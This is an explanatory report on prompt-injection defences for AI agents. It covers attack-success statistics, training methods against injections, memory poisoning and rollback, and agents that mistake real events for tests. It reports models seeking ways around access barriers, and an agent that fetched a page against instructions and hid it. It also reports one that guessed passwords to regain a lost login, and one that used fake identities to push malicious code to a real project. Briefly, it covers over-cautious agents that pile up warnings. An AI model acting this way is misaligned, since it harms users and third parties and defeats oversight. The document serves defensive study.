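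Developers' published guidance includes both responses to a suspected attack and rules that apply whatever the cause of a change. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* describes the first kind. Anthropic trains Claude on simulated web pages that contain injections and rewards it for recognising and refusing the malicious instructions. Separate classifiers scan all untrusted content and adjust Claude's behaviour when they detect an attack.

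OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a confirmation policy that specifies when the agent should pause for the user's approval, for example before a purchase. The policy works even when the agent suspects nothing, so it also catches honest misunderstandings. OpenAI tested it in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. It cut the rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% for the older model GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 6.8% to 4.3% for GPT-6 Astra.

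OpenAI also wants its models to respect a barrier such as an access-denied message, even when they can't see a reason for it. In tests of mostly low-stakes cases, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier 64% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 19%. According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI's guidance from March 2026 advises developers to design systems that limit the damage from a successful manipulation, because they can't count on recognising every malicious input.

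### How well current models resist

How often attacks succeed depends heavily on whether the attacker can adapt. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports three tests that the company describes as adaptive. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios in which at least one did.

| Test | Attacker | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 with safeguards |
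|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser, 129 scenarios | Professional testers, 10 attempts per scenario | 31.5% (81) | 3.7% (11) | 0% (0) |
| Screen control, 14 scenarios | Program optimised on the same scenarios, 200 attempts each | 7.1% (7) | 0.5% (1) | 0.3% (1) |
| Coding, 40 scenarios | Program optimised against earlier models, 200 attempts each | 7.0% (23) | 0.6% (13) | 0.2% (4) |

The 0% in the browser test applies only with "auto mode", which scans incoming text for injections and blocks dangerous actions. For some models, these safeguards matter more than the model's own resistance. Attackers succeeded against the more powerful Claude Mythos 5 in 71 of the 129 browser scenarios without the safeguards and in none with them.

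Finding no successful attacks in 129 scenarios is strong evidence, but not proof, that the agent is immune. If attacks succeeded in 2% of scenarios like these, a test of this size would still find none about 7% of the time.

Repetition helped the attacker considerably in the coding tests. Fewer than 1 attempt in 150 succeeded against Opus 5 without safeguards, but with 200 attempts per scenario the attacker succeeded in a third of the scenarios. Anthropic notes that real attackers rarely get so many attempts at one target or the chance to practise on it. But they can put one injection on a public page that many agents will read. If it works on 0.2% of visits, 10,000 visits would produce about 20 successes.

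Another test in the same document used a fixed list of 1,130 attacks that did not adapt to the model under test. People had found these attacks in a competition run by the security company Gray Swan, and the attacks worked on several models. The chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeded was 2.0% for Opus 5 and 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

OpenAI reported 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, also within 15 attempts, on a larger Gray Swan list of 1,810 attacks. The larger list was probably harder, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0% in Anthropic's test and 27.0% in OpenAI's, so the fourfold gap between Astra and Opus 5 probably overstates the difference in their vulnerability. OpenAI's own automated attacker succeeded against Astra in 0.2% of attempts, down from 3.8% for its predecessor, but OpenAI had also used that attacker in training.

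The security vendor PromptArmor says that *FrontierBreach*, its benchmark of long business tasks, is the only known benchmark on which attacks have succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The claim suggests that successful attacks on this model are rare but do occur.

Resistance has improved quickly. VentureBeat reported that in February 2026, attackers who controlled what Claude Opus 4.6 saw on a screen had succeeded in 78.6% of cases by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with safeguards. For Opus 5 in July, the equivalent figure was 1 scenario in 14, or 7%. Coding results seem to have worsened, since Opus 4.6 had let no attacks through in its coding test. But the later test probably used a stronger attacker, because Opus 4.8, a newer model than Opus 4.6, failed in 23 of that test's 40 scenarios. A 0% rate therefore applies only to the model and attacker tested. OpenAI acknowledged in December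 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

A design like CaMeL helps less when the model is more resistant to injections. If injections succeed 0.2% of the time and each success does as much harm as losing 100 completed tasks, the average attack does as much harm as losing 0.2 tasks. In the GPT-4o comparison, CaMeL completed 0.29 fewer tasks per task attempted, so it would not be worthwhile even if every task contained an attack. If each success did as much harm as losing 10,000 tasks, as emptying a bank account might, CaMeL would be worthwhile once about 1 task in 70 contained an attack. Both results assume that CaMeL would reduce a newer model's task completion by as much as it reduced GPT-4o's.

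### Training against injections

Training can make a model more resistant, but it matters which attacks the model is trained on. In a common method, the model is given a text with an injection and two responses, and learns to prefer the secure response, which does the user's task, over the insecure one, which obeys the injection. Fixed attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time against Meta-SecAlign, a model trained this way, but Chen and colleagues report that adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time.

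They trace part of the weakness to the formula that the training minimises. Let r be how many times as likely the model is to give the secure response as the insecure one when it reads the injected text. Let r₀ be the same ratio for the original, undefended model. The training minimises

loss = −log σ(β log(r / r₀))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and β sets how strongly the comparison counts. In Meta-SecAlign, r₀ comes from the original model reading the injected text, which is exactly where that model behaves badly. SecPO, the method that Chen and colleagues propose, takes r₀ from the original model reading the same text without the injection. An ideal model would respond to the injected text as the original responds to the clean one. The trainers can measure that response because they inserted the injection themselves.

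For example, suppose the original model is nine times as likely to obey the injection as to do the user's task, so r₀ = 1/9. With the clean text, it is 99 times as likely to give the secure response, so r₀ = 99. Suppose also that after some training, the model gives either response equally often (r = 1). With β = 1, the older formula, which uses r₀ = 1/9, gives a loss of only 0.1, so further training changes the model little. SecPO uses r₀ = 99 and gives a loss of 4.6, so training continues to make the secure response more likely.

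They also train on stronger attacks. A program makes up to 240 attempts to find an injection that works, and the model then trains on the result. On AgentDojo, an adaptive attacker with 800 attempts per task succeeded against the resulting 27-billion-parameter model in 8.8% of cases, compared with 78.8% for Meta-SecAlign. The model did about as well as the undefended model on nine tests of ordinary ability. But it learned to ignore all instructions in untrusted text, so these results do not cover the to-do list or the installation guide.

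Collecting more attacks to train on does not by itself make a model more resistant. In a November 2026 experiment described by Zorz, researchers at universities in Canada, China and Sweden ran two attack programs against the same small model on 560 practice tasks. PISmith found 7,132 working attacks and RL-Hammer found 4,282. The researchers then retrained one copy of the model on each collection and tried three new attacks on both copies. In the worst case, the attack succeeded in 19 of 40 tasks against the copy trained on the larger collection, and in 11 against the other copy.

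That difference could be partly luck, because there were only 40 tasks, chosen because simple attacks had already worked on them. The larger collection also gave the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons. The researchers think the programs keep reusing a trick once it works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished. Both programs check for variety by comparing wording, so a program can pass the check by changing capital letters. The model then learns from thousands of versions of a few tricks and remains vulnerable to others, much like the network classifier trained mainly on known attacks.

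PIPETTE rewards an attack program for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check before each action whether it serves the user's request. Attackers that rewrote their injections about 250 times still succeeded in up to 10% of the 40 hard tasks. The trained agent completed 65.0% of ordinary tasks, up from 61.9% before training, so the training had not made it too cautious to do them.

### Memory

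Most agents don't retain an injection after the session ends unless it has reached their long-term memory. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) describe in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* how false observations can contaminate memory, which can alter later plans and in turn lead the agent to misuse its tools. In the 22 attack studies they examined most closely, memory was a common target, but threats that persist or unfold over a long time received less testing.

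Even a weak attack becomes more likely to succeed if it persists across sessions. Suppose a planted note has a 0.2% chance of misleading the agent each time the agent reads it. If the agent reads the note once in each of 500 sessions, and the readings are independent, the note has a 63% chance of misleading it at least once.

An agent can also come to trust a note more as the note ages. An agent that reads on a web page that the coffee shop has a new bank account may save this as a fact about the shop. Months later, the note looks like the agent's own knowledge. The agent should therefore record where each note came from, as CaMeL's interpreter does for values within one task.

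With that record, the agent can quarantine notes it takes from outside text. It can use a quarantined note at once when a mistake would do little harm and be easy to reverse, such as when finding the checkout button on a redesigned page. It should not use the note to choose where to send money or private data until the user or an independent source confirms it. Several pages that repeat a claim do not count as independent if one person could have written them all. The user's own statements, such as a preference for dark roast coffee, can skip quarantine, so most ordinary learning continues as before.

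Rollback removes planted notes that the agent discovers after saving them. The simplest version restores an old copy of the memory, which loses everything the agent has learned since. If the agent records which notes it derived from which others, it can delete only the affected notes. Suppose it has saved 200 notes since the last copy. Three came from a malicious page, and five more relied on those three. The agent can delete these eight and keep the other 192. It still has to review any payments or messages that relied on the deleted notes, because deleting the notes does not undo those actions.

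A false alarm can also affect later sessions if the agent saves a warning about it. An agent that does this after every scare will gradually become harder to use. Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, includes advice on how to keep caution from building up when agents ask for unnecessary approvals or hold back routine work. Warnings in memory should therefore have a recorded source and an expiry date, like any other note.

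### Real events mistaken for tests

An agent can also be too quick to suspect that a situation is staged. Developers often test their models, and the models have learned to recognise signs of a test. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, found that GPT-6 Astra showed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort, according to Forkast.

Most of a deployed agent's tasks are not tests. Suppose 1 task in 1,000 is a test, and the agent suspects a test in 41% of tests and 1% of ordinary tasks. Only about 4% of its suspicions would be right. In the other 96%, it would be dealing with real accounts and real people.

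Anthropic documented a related mistake while monitoring internal use of Claude Opus 5. The agent had been told not to fetch web pages with command-line tools and to tell the user if a page was unavailable. It fetched a page with such a tool anyway and did not tell the user it had done so. An analysis of the model's internal activity suggested that it was considering how a grader would see its actions, although it was not in a training environment. Such analysis is indirect evidence of what the model was computing. Anthropic also reports that Opus 5 was less likely than earlier models to say it suspected a test, for reasons that remain unclear, and that its suspicions of a grader sometimes appeared only in its internal activity.

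During an evaluation, an early version of Opus 5 lost its login to a service by accident, much as the session expired on the coffee shop's website. It tried to get back in by guessing common passwords, then found another route that someone had left open. It should have reported the problem instead. An agent that assumes an examiner set up an obstacle for it to solve is more likely to try to force its way past it.

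An agent's action can cause real harm even when the agent correctly believes it is being tested. Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, reports that during an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 used fake identities to submit malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. According to Radar Digital's *Mythos 5 acted without authorization in 9 of 43 AISI tests* (2026), the model submitted the code to a real project and tried to persuade real developers to accept it.

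Mistaking a real situation for a test does far more harm than mistaking a test for a real situation. Suppose an agent gains 1 by cutting a corner in a test where nothing is at stake, and causes a loss of 100 by cutting the same corner in a real situation. It should cut the corner only if it is more than 99% sure that the situation is a test. Treating a test as real gives up only the gain of 1, and it shows the developers accurately how the agent behaves.

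Attackers can also exploit an agent that becomes less careful when it suspects a test. A thief could copy a checkout page and add a notice saying that it is a test site and that no payment will be taken. The notice won't help the thief if the agent acts as though the consequences are real whether or not it suspects a test.
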